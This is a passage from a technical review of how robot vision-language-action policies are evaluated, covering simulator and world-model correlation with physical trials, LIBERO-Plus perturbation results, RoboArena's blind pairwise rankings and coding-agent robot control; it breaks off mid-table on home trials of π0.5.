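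Open models were less reliable at the time. When Jain and colleagues tested one called Ctrl-World, it distorted object interactions so much that it clearly misranked the policies, with an MMRV of 0.22. In October 2026, *ProWorld*, *Beyond Successful Robot Demonstrations* and *Physical Canvas* reported much closer agreement with real performance for newer models.

| World model from | Comparison with physical robots | r |
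|---|---|---|
| *ProWorld* | 12 combinations of policy and task | 0.95 |
| *Beyond Successful Robot Demonstrations* | 6 policies, 90 sessions each | 0.98 |
| *Physical Canvas* | 3 policies, 4 tasks, three batches of 20 scenes | 0.89 |

Ctrl-World reached only 0.33 on *ProWorld*'s tasks. The 0.98 comes from a test that was easier because the model received all of each policy's actions in advance. The policy never had to react to a generated image, so the test did not include the feedback that makes errors grow.

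World models also tend to show failed attempts as successes. *DreamTrue* (2026) found that existing models often generated a completed task after the robot had missed its grasp, although it compared them with a physics simulator rather than a real robot. *Persistent Robot World Models* (2026) compared two world models with five real trials for each of three policies on three tasks, and both models made the tasks look easier than they were. *ProWorld* reduced this bias by adding recordings of failures to the training data. Based on its fitted line, a policy that always fails on the real robot would have a generated success rate of about 18% before the change and about 11% after it. The correlation rose only from 0.93 to 0.95, so it doesn't reflect most of the improvement.

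### Where prediction fails

The best correlations between simulated and real performance come mostly from tasks that involve moving rigid objects. SIMPLER's results on the can task barely changed when Li and colleagues varied the can's mass from 10 to 80 grams and the gripper's friction eightfold, but picking up a can leaves a lot of room for error. Jangir and colleagues say current simulators cannot faithfully reproduce plugging in a charger. World models also have trouble with contact. In one of Choromanski and colleagues' videos, a new object appears from nowhere while the gripper handles another.

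There is little evidence on how well simulated tests predict performance with cloth. Jain and colleagues left soft objects out of their scenes, even though RoboArena includes them. *WorldFailBench* (2026) tested six world models on a humanoid that swept up trash and collected clothes, with four versions of the policy for each task. Which model was most accurate depended on the task and on which aspect of failure the researchers measured. A world model that is accurate for sweeping may therefore need a separate check before anyone relies on it for collecting clothes.

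Training on the simulator can also make its scores less informative. After Jain and colleagues fine-tuned their VLAs on LIBERO, a popular simulated benchmark, nearly all of them scored between 90% and 95%, while their real performance ranged from poor to good. A small amount of tuning can help, as it did in *PolaRiS*. In *A Practical Recipe*, tuning raised REALM's average r from 0.79 to 0.88, and ten demonstrations per task worked best. With twenty, the simulated scores were a worse guide to which changes harmed each policy than they had been without tuning. According to the paper, the policies had overfitted to the simulated tasks and become less sensitive to changes such as new wording.

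A simulated test cannot show that a model handles a change badly if the test leaves that change out. In the real trials of *A Practical Recipe*, unfamiliar objects lowered performance more than any other change, but the paper's SIMPLER tests did not include them. VLA-Arena did include them, but rearranged objects appeared to be the greater problem there, so a developer relying on either set of simulated tests would have worked on the wrong weakness.

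Safety provides the clearest example of simulated tests that rank policies correctly but don't show whether they are ready for use. *MANIGUARD* (2026) tested three policies in four matched settings, with 30 simulated and 30 physical trials for each policy in each setting. The policies ranked in the same order in simulation and reality in every setting, but the simulated rate of safety violations had almost no correlation with the physical rate (r = 0.09). Simulation could still show how a policy might fail. One policy knocked an object over before opening a drawer in both the simulated and physical trials.

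### Cost and repeatability

Developers of simulated tests mostly agree that these tests cannot replace physical trials. Li and colleagues wanted a quick signal to guide development, and SIMPLER, running on one consumer graphics card, is about seven times faster than a real evaluation. Simulated trials can also start from identical positions every time, whereas physical trials vary because people reset the scene slightly differently and robots wear out. Choromanski and colleagues note that some physical tests would be too dangerous. In one generated video, a robot told to grab a block touched a person's hand, and the team then reproduced the behaviour safely with props.

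These are good reasons to use simulation to discard weak policies and find faults, but weaker reasons to use it to approve a policy, because approval depends on the absolute failure rate. To be 95% confident that a policy succeeds at least 99% of the time, a developer needs about 299 independent trials without a failure. At OpenVLA's pace of 2.4 minutes per trial, that takes about 12 hours for one task under one set of conditions. Simulated trials can replace those hours only if the simulator's failure rate is accurate to within about a percentage point, but the simulated success rates in these studies were often off by ten points or more.

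## Changing one condition at a time in simulation

Simulated success rates are often too inaccurate to show whether a policy is ready for use, but they can help identify which changes in conditions make it fail. Researchers take tasks on which a policy typically succeeds more than 90% of the time and change only one factor, such as the camera position. Any drop in success beyond chance variation then comes from that factor. Xie and colleagues did this with a physical robot, but a simulator can run far more trials.

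### LIBERO and its near-identical tests

Much of this work starts from LIBERO, a benchmark in which a simulated arm handles household objects. It has four suites of ten tasks, called Spatial, Object, Goal and Long. One task is to pick up the black bowl next to the cookie box and place it on a plate. Tasks in the Long suite have several steps. A fixed camera faces the arm, and a second camera is mounted on its wrist. Developers usually fine-tune a policy on LIBERO's demonstrations and then test it 50 times on each task.

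*LIBERO-PRO* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2025) explains why scores on this test are so high. The instruction, background, objects and goal are the same as in training. Only the objects' starting positions differ, by amounts too small to notice, so a policy that had memorised one path per task could pass. Scores are now so close together that they barely distinguish between models. *ZERITH V2.5* (2026) compared six variants of one model, which all scored between 97.58% and 97.87%.

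### Seven changes and ten models

*LIBERO-Plus* (Fei, Wang and colleagues, 2025) changed seven factors in LIBERO's 40 tasks, one at a time. It moved the fixed camera up to twice as far away, swung it 15 to 75 degrees around the scene, or turned it by 2 to 10 degrees. It changed the arm's starting joint angles by 0.1 to 0.5 (presumably radians). It also used a language model to reword the instructions, altered the lighting, put new textures on walls and tables, and blurred or fogged the images. Finally, it changed the layout by adding unfamiliar objects or moving the target.

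The table gives success rates in percent for five of the ten models. OpenVLA-OFT is a later version of OpenVLA that outputs a sequence of continuous commands at once. π0 is the predecessor of π0.5, and π0-FAST is a variant of π0 that outputs compressed action tokens. The last row gives the average drop across all ten models, in percentage points.

| Model | Unchanged | Camera | Arm start | Wording | Lighting | Background | Image noise | Layout |
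|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA | 76.5 | 1.1 | 4.1 | 26.8 | 4.4 | 25.3 | 19.3 | 31.6 |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 97.1 | 59.7 | 37.2 | 81.5 | 85.8 | 92.4 | 76.7 | 77.1 |
| OpenVLA-OFT without wrist camera | 95.3 | 16.8 | 43.7 | 73.2 | 68.2 | 92.5 | 51.4 | 72.3 |
| π0 | 94.2 | 15.8 | 6.6 | 61.0 | 79.6 | 78.5 | 79.4 | 70.4 |
| π0-FAST | 85.5 | 66.4 | 24.8 | 63.3 | 73.0 | 67.7 | 75.8 | 70.3 |
| Average drop, ten models | | 62 | 60 | 25 | 30 | 23 | 40 | 30 |

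Changing the camera position or the arm's starting pose lowered success rates far more than the other changes. π0 succeeded in 79.6% of trials under new lighting but in only 6.6% when the arm started in a new pose. The modest drop from rewording the instructions is harder to interpret, because OpenVLA-OFT performed some tasks almost as well with a blank instruction.

A policy trained with a fixed camera can learn to link image position directly to movement, such as reaching further left when the bowl appears in a certain part of the picture. If the camera moves, that rule no longer works, even if the policy still recognises the bowl. For example, the model in *Decoupling the Declarative from the Procedural in Vision-Language-Action Models* (Tsagkas, Sochopoulos and colleagues, 2026) locates the target on a grid laid over the image and learns to move according to the grid position. In the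 LIBERO tests, the simulator gave it the objects' exact outlines, so recognition was not the problem. Camera changes still cut its success rate from 88.6% to 9.8%, while lighting changes lowered it by only 1.6 points.

Starting the arm in a new pose puts the robot outside the demonstrated states from the first step. Ross and Bagnell showed that nothing limits the policy's error rate in such states. The new pose also moves the wrist camera, which may be why OpenVLA-OFT did slightly worse under this change with a wrist camera than without one.

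### What the wrist camera contributes

The wrist camera helped with most other factors. After the fixed camera moved, OpenVLA-OFT succeeded in 59.7% of trials with the wrist camera and 16.8% without it. The model also did better with the wrist camera under new lighting and image noise.

Fei and colleagues replaced camera images with black frames to test how much the policies relied on each view. Success fell to nearly zero when both views were black, but three models still succeeded in 43.0%, 43.6% and 67.3% of trials when only the fixed camera's view was black. The wrist camera sees the object and gripper from close up, and lighting changes affect its view less. The success rates of OpenVLA, Nora and WorldVLA, which use only the fixed camera, fell by 50 to 72 percentage points under new lighting.

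LIBERO-Plus never moves the wrist camera relative to the hand, so its camera test misses a serious weakness. In *AnyCamVLA*, Heo, Woo and colleagues (2026) moved each camera separately on the Long suite, where π0.5 normally succeeds in 92.4% of trials. Its success rate averaged 49.0% when they moved the fixed camera and 28.6% when they moved the wrist camera. The two sets of shifts are not comparable in size, but moving the wrist camera 3 cm could halve the success rate. A knock to the camera mount could plausibly have the same effect on a physical robot.

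### Two changes at once

In a new home, the camera position, lighting and objects may all differ from training, so the separate drops are useful for prediction only if there is a rule for combining them. Fei and colleagues tested OpenVLA-OFT on every pair of six factors, leaving out wording, with 2,000 trials per condition. Let D_i be 1 if change i is present and 0 otherwise, and let Y be 1 if the robot succeeds. Their measure is

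Δ_ij = P(D_i = 1, D_j = 1 | Y = 1) − P(D_i = 1 | Y = 1) × P(D_j = 1 | Y = 1).

This is the covariance of the two changes among successful trials, with equal weight given to four conditions: neither change, each change alone, and both. It is zero if each change removes the same fraction of successes whether or not the other is present. A negative value means that the two changes together leave fewer successes than those fractions would predict.

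For example, new backgrounds alone lowered OpenVLA-OFT's success rate from 97.1% to 85.8% in this experiment, which removed about 12% of its successes. With only the camera moved, the rate was 57.3%, and losing 12% of those successes would have left about 51%. The actual rate with both changes was 37.7%, so the new backgrounds removed about a third of the remaining successes. Δ for this pair is about −0.016, which looks small because Δ is a difference between probabilities, not success rates.

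Δ was negative for all 15 pairs of changes. Twelve of these results were statistically significant at the 5% level, but only five would remain so after a strict correction for running 15 tests. The result also depends on how independence is defined. When the camera was moved and the arm started in a new position, the model succeeded 19% of the time. Multiplying the two effects predicts 23%, while subtracting both drops from the original success rate predicts zero. Neither rule is reliable. The experiment tested only one model and no combinations of three or more changes.

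### Moving the objects

LIBERO-Plus's layout factor combines two changes, adding unfamiliar objects and moving the target. The added objects barely affected five of the ten models, including π0, but moving the target caused much larger drops in performance. Fei and colleagues conclude that the models had partly learned where the target usually is rather than what it looks like.

Zhou and colleagues moved objects farther. The success rates of OpenVLA and π0 fell to zero once the displacement exceeded 0.2 simulator length units, while π0.5 still succeeded in some trials up to about 0.4. The arm often reached for the object's old position. On the Goal suite, π0.5 succeeded in 38% of trials with moved objects, and the other two models never succeeded.

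Zhou and colleagues argue that LIBERO scores above 90% largely reflect memorisation. Their evidence is strong for object positions. But LIBERO's demonstrations keep each object in nearly the same place, so fine-tuning on them does little to teach a policy to locate it. The result is therefore better evidence of what this training set teaches than of what a VLA can learn.

LIBERO-PRO is also better for detecting collapses in performance than for ranking models that perform similarly. *Continuous Reasoning for Vision-Language-Action* (2026) follows the official procedure, which bases each reported score on 200 trials, so a score near 50% is uncertain by about seven points in either direction.

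### What remains hard for newer models

*Geometric Action Model for Robot Policy Learning* (2026) reports LIBERO-Plus results for three stronger models. The paper's own model, GAM, builds on a network trained to infer three-dimensional shape from images, and Cosmos-Policy builds on a video generator. The table shows success rates in percent.

| Model | Unchanged | Camera | Arm start | Wording | Lighting | Background | Image noise | Layout |
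|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5 | 96.9 | 72.0 | 76.6 | 86.5 | 96.1 | 95.2 | 86.7 | 86.0 |
| Cosmos-Policy | 98.5 | 73.4 | 63.3 | 89.3 | 98.9 | 83.5 | 89.3 | 84.0 |
| GAM | 97.6 | 83.1 | 70.0 | 84.8 | 97.2 | 94.3 | 95.3 | 79.1 |

Tsagkas and colleagues use the same π0.5 scores in their comparison. Lighting changes lower π0.5's score by less than one point, compared with nearly 15 for π0 in 2025, and simulated lighting is nearly a solved problem for all three models. The arm's starting position and the camera position remain the hardest factors for π0.5 and Cosmos-Policy. No model scores above 77% when the arm starts in a new position. Even GAM, which is designed to handle new viewpoints, loses more than 14 points when the camera moves, and it loses over 18 when the layout changes.

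These scores come from the final LIBERO-Plus benchmark, which differs slightly from the test used for the first table. Fei and colleagues generated 14,000 altered tasks, removed those that all or most of their models solved, rebalanced the rest and kept 10,030. Under camera changes, OpenVLA-OFT scores 56.4% on the final set and 59.7% on the original.

Extra training also helped more with camera changes than with new arm starting positions. Fei and colleagues fine-tuned a version of OpenVLA-OFT on more than 20,000 simulated demonstrations that varied every factor except the arm's starting position. Success rose from 55.6% to 92.8% under camera changes, but only from 21.7% to 30.3% with new arm starting positions. Varied training data can evidently fix much of the camera problem, but the data has to vary the factor that causes the failures.

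### Adapting to a moved camera

Heo and colleagues handle camera changes by altering the policy's input, without retraining the policy. A separate network uses the images from the moved cameras to redraw the scene as the training cameras would have seen it, which takes about 37 milliseconds for two views. When the fixed camera moved by a large amount, this raised π0.5's success rate from 45.0% to 92.5%, averaged over the four suites.

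The method requires the camera positions from training and the current ones. It can fail if large parts of the scene are hidden or if a single camera is far from the original viewpoint. In simulation, the redrawing network also needed extra training on simulated images. Without that training, π0.5 scored 33.2% on the Long suite, below the 49.0% it scored with no correction. On a physical arm, the network without this extra training kept success close to its level from the training viewpoint, over four tasks with ten trials each.

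Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *VLA Models Are More Generalizable Than You Think*, instead correct what the policy extracts from the image. π0.5's image encoder describes each patch of the picture with a list of 2,048 numbers, F. Their simplest method replaces F with

F̂ = (1 + γ) ⊙ F + β,

where ⊙ means multiplying entry by entry. Only γ and β are trained, about 4,000 numbers in total, using one demonstration per task from the new viewpoint. This raised π0.5's success rate across new viewpoints from 48.5% to 87.1%. Small adjustments inside the image encoder, with 4.7 million parameters, reached 90.8%. A standard fine-tuning method with 467 million trainable parameters reached 90.3%.

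Li, Zhang and colleagues conclude that moving the camera mainly disrupts how the policy encodes the scene, not its ability to choose actions. In support of this, the frozen action network worked again once they corrected its visual input. They did not test new starting positions for the arm, where it has to follow a different path and correcting the visual input may not be enough.

### How much the drops depend on the experimenter

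Simulated tests that change one condition at a time are easy to repeat and use the same scenes for every model. Running LIBERO-Plus's 10,030 trials on physical robots would take about 400 hours of human work per model at the pace of OpenVLA's physical evaluation.

The size of each drop depends on how much the experimenter changes the condition. In Heo and colleagues' tests, π0.5 succeeded in 92.4% of trials after small shifts of the fixed camera, 72.2% after medium shifts and 45.0% after large ones. A paper could report any of these as its success rate with a moved camera. A 30-degree camera shift and a dimmer lamp also have no common unit, so the ranking of factors holds only for the ranges that Fei and colleagues chose. A developer who knows how much cameras and lighting vary in customers' homes could choose more relevant ranges.

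LIBERO-Plus sorts its tasks into five difficulty levels by how many of four models solved them, from all four at the easiest level to none at the hardest. Those four models therefore necessarily do worse as the level rises, and the levels do not measure the physical size of a change.

Fine-tuning also affects the results, sometimes more than the choice of model. *Geometric Action Model for Robot Policy Learning* lists π0 at 61.0% under camera changes and 40.8% with new arm starting positions, whereas Fei and colleagues measured 13.8% and 6.0% on the final benchmark. Different fine-tuning most likely explains the gap. Two modified versions of π0.5 tested in the same paper scored 94.0% and 95.3% on standard LIBERO but 25.7% and 47.5% on LIBERO-Plus, where π0.5 itself scored 84.6%.

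Narrow fine-tuning may therefore make a model look more brittle than its pretrained version. Heo and colleagues saw a related effect when they fine-tuned π0.5 on new viewpoints for a single task. It got worse at the other nine tasks from new viewpoints, and its success from the original viewpoint also declined. Pretraining clearly helps. GAM scored 99.6% on the Object suite with pretraining and 98.4% without it. On altered versions of those tasks, it scored 89.7% with pretraining and 73.4% without it. None of these studies compares the same model before and after narrow fine-tuning on tasks it could do both times, so they do not show how much of the brittleness comes from the fine-tuning.

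The ranking of factors may also change on a physical robot. In *A Practical Recipe*, one simulator predicted real performance poorly when lighting and image quality were altered, so a dim kitchen may impair π0.5 even though simulated lighting changes barely affected it. The supplement to the conference version of *LIBERO-Plus* reports a small test in which a real robot picked up cookies. Its success rate was 66.7% in the normal set-up and 26.7% with either a new background or a moved camera. In simulation, new backgrounds had caused the smallest average drop. Judging by these rates, the test probably had only about 15 trials per factor, too few to establish a different ranking.

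## Controlled and blind tests on physical robots

Physical trials are slow, so real-robot tests that change one thing at a time are small, but they include real friction, camera noise and motor lag. Blind comparisons between policies do not control the conditions, but they cover a much wider range of scenes and tasks.

### Visual, semantic and behavioural changes

*A Taxonomy for Evaluating Generalist Robot Manipulation Policies* (Gao, Belkhale and colleagues, 2025) proposes STAR-Gen, a scheme for classifying changes to a base task, such as "put carrot on plate". A change is visual if it alters the images the robot may see at the start, semantic if it alters the instruction, and behavioural if an expert would have to move differently. A new plate colour is purely visual, and asking for "the orange object" instead of the carrot is purely semantic. A carrot that is heavier but looks the same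 is a purely behavioural change, and a difficult one because the first camera image doesn't show the extra weight.

Many changes combine these properties. Moving the carrot is both a visual and a behavioural change, and replacing it with a zucchini and changing the instruction to match is all three. Gao and colleagues divide the seven possible combinations, which include each property on its own, into 22 narrower axes, such as viewpoint and object position.

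They tested 13 of the axes on a robot arm in a replica of a sink scene from Bridge V2, a public set of robot demonstrations. The three models were OpenVLA, a smaller relative called MiniVLA, and a third-party reimplementation of π0. Each was trained on Bridge V2 and on 10 or 50 demonstrations of each base task in the test scene, so its training covered the unchanged tasks. Each model had five trials in each of 59 conditions, for a total of 885 trials across the three models. The table adds up the three models' results for most of the axes.

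| Change | Successes | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | 51 of 60 | 85% |
| Plate in a different colour | 31 of 45 | 69% |
| Lower table | 37 of 60 | 62% |
| Extra objects, or a recoloured sink | 69 of 120 | 58% |
| Target object in a new position | 63 of 120 | 53% |
| Different verb in the instruction | 28 of 60 | 47% |
| Target object with a new size or shape | 14 of 60 | 23% |
| Target object described by its colour | 14 of 60 | 23% |
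| Target object replaced by another kind | 11 of 60 | 18% |
| Camera in a new position | 8 of 60 | 13% |
| New action, such as rotating the knife | 3 of 30 | 10% |

Purely visual changes, apart from moving the camera, reduced success the least. Gao and colleagues suggest that pretraining on web images teaches a model to tolerate a new colour but not to produce a new movement. They advise developers to work first on behavioural changes and viewpoint. Adding questions about images to OpenVLA's training raised its success under visual changes from 30% to 45%, but the model still failed all ten trials with a moved camera.

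The models handled language surprisingly poorly, given that all three build on pretrained vision-language models. None ever picked up the carrot when the instruction described it as the same colour as a basketball. Each starting scene had two possible base tasks, so a policy could not infer the task from the scene alone.

These totals combine tasks with very different results. With the camera moved, π0 succeeded in all five trials with the knife and in none of the other fifteen. Gao and colleagues created the new sink colours by editing the camera images with software rather than changing the physical sink.

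In a second study, the same researchers ran 390 trials on ALOHA 2, a two-armed robot, using harder tasks such as folding a dress. Gemini Robotics On-Device, a VLA from Google DeepMind, where several of the researchers work, made more progress than either a diffusion policy or a reimplementation of π0. It could also follow instructions translated into another language, which the other two almost never managed. Outsiders would find this result hard to repeat because all three models learned from a private data set of thousands of hours.

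### New positions and new objects on ALOHA

Zhang, Qi and Zheng (2025), in *Experiences from Benchmarking Vision-Language-Action Models for Robotic Manipulation*, compared four models on a mobile version of the ALOHA robot. The tasks were wiping a dish, putting a sponge in a pot, unzipping a bag and folding shorts. They first tested the models with familiar objects in familiar places, then with familiar objects in random places, and finally with unfamiliar objects in random places. The table gives average success rates over the four tasks, in percent.

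| Model | Familiar | New positions | New objects and positions |
|---|---|---|---|
| π0 | 72.3 | 66.8 | 58.5 |
| ACT | 48.3 | 17.8 | 5.5 |
| RDT-1B | 13.5 | 6.8 | 6.3 |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 13.0 | 6.5 | 6.0 |

ACT is a small imitation policy with no pretraining and no language input. It wiped the familiar dish about as often as π0 did (86% vs. 87%), but with new dishes in new places it succeeded 12% of the time, compared with 81% for π0. Both models were trained on the same demonstrations, so π0's broad pretraining is the most likely reason for the difference, although their designs also differ.

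π0 lost the most on the task that needs the most precision. Its success at unzipping a bag fell from 67% to 56% with new positions and to 37% with new bags as well. Misalignments of less than a centimetre caused many of the failures across the models. OpenVLA-OFT and RDT-1B moved the gripper to roughly the right place about 80% of the time and then missed the grasp.

RDT-1B and OpenVLA-OFT lost only about seven points each, but their success rates were already low. OpenVLA-OFT succeeds in 97% of standard LIBERO trials but only 13% here, so its LIBERO score predicts little about how it performs on a different robot with harder tasks. The comparison between models isn't entirely even, because Zhang and colleagues trained π0 and ACT separately for each task and the other two on all the tasks together. They also report 50 trials for each task and setting, but 50 pass-or-fail trials cannot produce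 a rate such as 87%. The exact percentages are therefore doubtful, though the large differences are probably real.

### Dim light, a smaller box and a moved table

When a humanoid walks, a small error changes where its hands need to go. In *HAF-VLA*, Gu, Hou and colleagues (2026) adapted π0.5 to plan walking and head movements first, then the waist, then the arms and hands. They compared the adapted model with ordinary π0.5 on Tian Gong humanoids, using 120 demonstrations per task. The table gives average progress scores over ten trials, with partial credit for each stage of a task, so these are not success rates.

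| Task and change | HAF-VLA | π0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Carry a box: dim lighting | 86.7 → 83.3 | 70.0 → 60.0 |
| Carry a box: smaller box | 86.7 → 76.7 | 70.0 → 50.0 |
| Carry a box: table moved 30 cm | 86.7 → 73.3 | 70.0 → 40.0 |
| Fetch clothes: start 20 cm farther back | 53.3 → 43.3 | 53.3 → 36.7 |
| Load laundry: unfamiliar chair near the path | 66.7 → 40.0 | 53.3 → 26.7 |

On the box task, both models' scores fell least in dim light and most when the table was moved. All the scores are multiples of about 3.3, so HAF-VLA's drop in dim light apparently amounts to one missed stage in ten trials, which could easily be chance. The 30-point drop for π0.5 with the moved table is less likely to be chance. Both models scored 26.7 points lower with the unfamiliar chair, even though the robot never had to touch it.

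### Do the same changes matter in simulation?

The simulated and physical results agree most clearly on the effect of moving the camera. OpenVLA almost never succeeded with a moved camera in the simulated LIBERO-Plus tests, and on Gao and colleagues' robot it fell from 14 successes in 20 trials to none. The effects of lighting also look similar, since simulated lighting changes barely affected π0.5 and dim light had the smallest effect of the changes to the box task.

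Moving objects to new positions hurt π0 far more in simulation than on a physical robot. It failed completely in LIBERO-PRO once objects had moved far enough, but lost only 5.5 points on the ALOHA robot. The training data probably explains much of the difference, because Zhang and colleagues deliberately varied object positions in their demonstrations, while LIBERO's demonstrations hardly vary them. Objects also moved different distances in the two tests, so the results don't conflict.

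The target's size and shape strongly affected performance on hardware, but neither is among LIBERO-Plus's seven factors. Changing the verb in an instruction lowered the scores of Gao and colleagues' models by 38 points, compared with an average of 25 for rewording in LIBERO-Plus, where a policy can sometimes succeed without using the instruction. The hardware tests did not vary the arm's starting pose, which was one of the two most harmful changes in simulation. The closest test moved the humanoid's starting point back by 20 cm.

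### RoboArena's blind comparisons

One-factor tests cover only the changes that the experimenter thought of. In *RoboArena*, Atreya, Pertsch and colleagues (2025) instead let evaluators at seven universities choose their own scenes and tasks, which ranged from putting a cup in a basket to folding a towel. All the evaluators used the DROID platform, a single robot arm on a movable table.

For each comparison, a central server picks two policies at random. The evaluator arranges a scene, types an instruction and runs one policy after the other from closely matched starting positions. The policies run on remote computers, and the evaluator sees only their network addresses. The evaluator then gives each policy a progress score from 0 to 100, says which one was better and explains why.

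The usual way to turn such preferences into a ranking is the Bradley-Terry model. It gives each policy a strength θ and assumes that

P(A beats B) = σ(θ_A − θ_B), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)).

Two policies of equal strength each have a 50% chance of being preferred, and a policy whose strength is 1 higher than the other's has a 73% chance. Fitting the model means finding the strengths that make the recorded preferences most likely.

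This version assumes that every comparison takes place under the same conditions. On a very hard task both policies fail, and on a very easy one both succeed, so neither reveals much about which is better. Atreya and colleagues therefore added task difficulty:

P(A beats B) = Σ_t ν_t × σ(θ_A + ψ_A,t − τ_t) × [1 − σ(θ_B + ψ_B,t − τ_t)].

The model sorts comparisons into hidden groups of tasks, numbered t. ν_t is the share of comparisons in a group, τ_t is the group's difficulty, and ψ accounts for a policy being unusually good or bad at that group. The first σ is the chance that A solves the task, and the bracket is the chance that B does not. Because nobody labels the groups, an algorithm alternates between estimating which group each comparison belongs to and updating the other numbers.

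Suppose policy A has strength 1, policy B has strength 0, and neither has a speciality. On a task of difficulty 0.5, A succeeds and B fails 39% of the time, and the reverse happens 14% of the time. At difficulty 4, those figures fall to about 5% and 2%, and both policies nearly always fail. A model that leaves out task difficulty could wrongly count these shared failures as evidence that the policies are equally good.

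The team collected 612 comparisons among seven policies, all based on π0 or on PaliGemma, the vision-language model inside π0. To check the method, evaluators also ran the other five policies on every task, which brought the total to 4,284 trials. The ranking from blind pairs matched the ranking from all these trials more closely than a conventional test with 17 fixed tasks did, and about 100 comparisons were enough for a good ranking. The check somewhat favours RoboArena, because the blind-pair ranking and the full ranking come from the same scenes and evaluators.

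### How the policies failed

The seven policies were most reliable at picking up, placing and pushing objects and at simple opening and closing. They had more trouble with tools, cloth, precise alignment and instructions with several steps. Some froze partway through a task.

Atreya and colleagues used a language model to summarise the evaluators' comments on each policy, with links to the videos as evidence. The strongest policy, π0-FAST-DROID, often froze after a first mistake or carried an object to the right place without letting go. It sometimes picked up an object that resembled the target instead, and it moved when told to do "absolutely nothing". It handled moderate clutter but did worse in dim light.

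The policies generally coped well with different camera positions, which seems to contradict Gao and colleagues' results. The training data may again explain the difference. According to Gao and colleagues' survey of earlier work, the DROID data set covers changes of viewpoint but Bridge V2 does not. DROID robots also have a wrist camera, which Gao and colleagues' set-up lacked.

### Why a ranking gives no success rate

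RoboArena ranks policies by their strength, θ. The value of θ has no absolute meaning, because adding the same number to every policy's strength and every task's difficulty leaves all the predictions unchanged.

When evaluators prefer whichever policy finishes the task, pairwise comparisons can produce the same ranking at very different success rates. If policy A succeeds 80% of the time and policy B 50%, A wins 80% of the comparisons in which only one succeeds. If A succeeds 4% of the time and B 1%, A still wins about 80% of them. A might be useful to a customer only in the first case.

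Preferences also depend on more than success. In 11% of RoboArena's comparisons, the preference did not match the progress scores, often because both policies got equally far but one moved more smoothly or needed fewer attempts. Atreya and colleagues recommend reporting average progress alongside the ranking.

A simulated benchmark from Nvidia illustrates the difference between a model's rank and its success rate. Nvidia says the benchmark's ranking correlates strongly with RoboArena's. But π0-FAST, the model behind RoboArena's first leader, succeeded in only 23.3%, 8.8% and 6.4% of trials in three sets of tests. It was 18th on RoboArena's leaderboard by mid-2026, so its rank also depended on which rivals had entered.

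Even a success rate from RoboArena would not measure how performance differs between the lab and the field, because the evaluators have no reason to repeat their tasks under conditions like those in training. The scenes were also at universities, so trials in people's homes are a separate kind of evidence.

### Standard tests and public leaderboards

Blind testing protects against evaluators who favour a particular policy, but the 2025 study did not test whether it also protects against deliberate cheating. In *Benchmark manipulation allegations on RoboArena* (June 2026), Pertsch, one of RoboArena's leaders, reported some evidence of manipulation and said the maintainers had taken steps to protect the benchmark. Later standings therefore deserve more caution than the original 612 comparisons.

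*RoboDojo* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) uses nearly the opposite design. Developers connect their policies remotely to robots with fixed hardware, lighting, object layouts and reset procedures. The benchmark has 42 simulated tasks and 18 physical ones, which run on three robot models (the ARX X5, Piper and Piper X). The leaderboard had 30 policies at launch, and a non-profit foundation maintains it without commercial funding.

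RoboDojo's simulated tasks separately measure abilities that a simple pick-and-place test would combine. In one memory task, a conveyor belt carries an object out of sight, and the robot must later pick out a matching one. The generalisation tests place up to 25 distracting objects on the table. The physical robots are tested under fixed conditions, so success rates from different months can be compared, which RoboArena's changing scenes do not allow. But a policy that does well under RoboDojo's lighting could still fail in a dim kitchen.

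### Language models that control robots by writing code

By late 2026, general-purpose language models that control robots by writing code had overtaken VLAs on robot benchmarks. Playground's *The Robot Frontier Is Accelerating* (2026) reports that two such models, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, ranked first and second in the company's index on 23 November, ahead of every dedicated robot model.

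*Thinking VLA* (Lu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) points out that a conventional VLA has no separate step for planning or checking. Conventional VLAs are fast, however. HAF-VLA computes its next movements in about 0.12 seconds.

A coding agent writes a program instead. Typically the program calls ready-made functions that take a picture, locate an object or move the gripper to given coordinates, and ordinary control software drives the motors. The agent runs the program, checks the result and rewrites the code if something went wrong. It can therefore reason about a new task without having seen a demonstration, and a person can read its plan. But it is slow, which matters when an object slips and the robot has a fraction of a second to respond.

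The two approaches may fail under different changes. A program can calculate an object's location from the camera's measured position, so moving the camera might require only a new measurement, while π0 depends on what it learned in training. The program's advantage here is plausible, but a high index ranking cannot confirm it.

Some VLAs now reason before they move. Lu and colleagues' model writes down the next subgoal, generates an image of the result and reasons about how to reach it before producing movements. The extra reasoning takes time here too, but the model averaged 85% success on five physical tasks with 20 trials each, compared with 69% for a version that wrote only a short description of the next subtask.

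Playground puts the odds that GPT-6.2 Astra outscores π0 on the same benchmark at about 100 to 1. But on the physical robots of the RoboDojo-RC benchmark, the top language model fully completes only about one in ten of the hardest tasks. As in RoboArena, a model can win most comparisons without a high success rate.

Each completed task takes about 30 minutes and costs $115 in model use. Playground expects fewer failures alone to cut those figures to about 3 minutes and $12 if the model finishes nine tasks in ten. Evidently the current figures include failed attempts, and a single attempt must already take about 3 minutes and cost about $12.

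The leading model's odds of beating π0 doubled about every five months for two years, and about every five weeks from September 2026. Dedicated robot models also improved, but at the earlier, five-month rate. GPT-6.2 Astra rates far above what its coding scores predict, so better coding explains only part of the rise. Playground believes that AI companies have begun training their models specifically for robots, though it acknowledges that public results cannot establish the cause.

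Playground projects that if the recent three-month pace lasts another year, the best system will finish about nine in ten of the hardest RoboDojo-RC tasks. At the slower two-year pace, it would finish about a quarter. Three months is a short period from which to project a year ahead, and Playground sells model evaluations, so it benefits from interest in such rankings.

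## Trials in homes that were not in the training data

RoboArena's evaluators chose their own scenes, but all of those scenes were at universities. People's homes have stiffer drawers, more unusual bedding and more clutter, and nobody has arranged them for a robot. Physical Intelligence and Figure have both tested robots in homes that their training data did not include, though mostly on chores that it did.

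### Cleaning unfamiliar kitchens and bedrooms

*π0.5* (Black, Brown and colleagues, 2025) reports tests of Physical Intelligence's VLA of the same name on wheeled robots with two arms. The training data included about 400 hours of recordings of such robots doing housework in about 100 homes, but these supplied only 2.4% of the examples in the first phase of training. The rest came from sources including arms fixed in place in other homes, various laboratory robots, and captioned images from the web. When told to clean the bedroom, π0.5 first generates a subtask in words, such as "pick up the pillow", and then computes the movements for it.

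The team measured performance on four chores. Training had covered all four, but not in the test rooms.

| Chore | What earns points | Maximum |
|---|---|---|
| Dishes in the sink | Picking up each of four dishes, and placing each in the sink | 8 |
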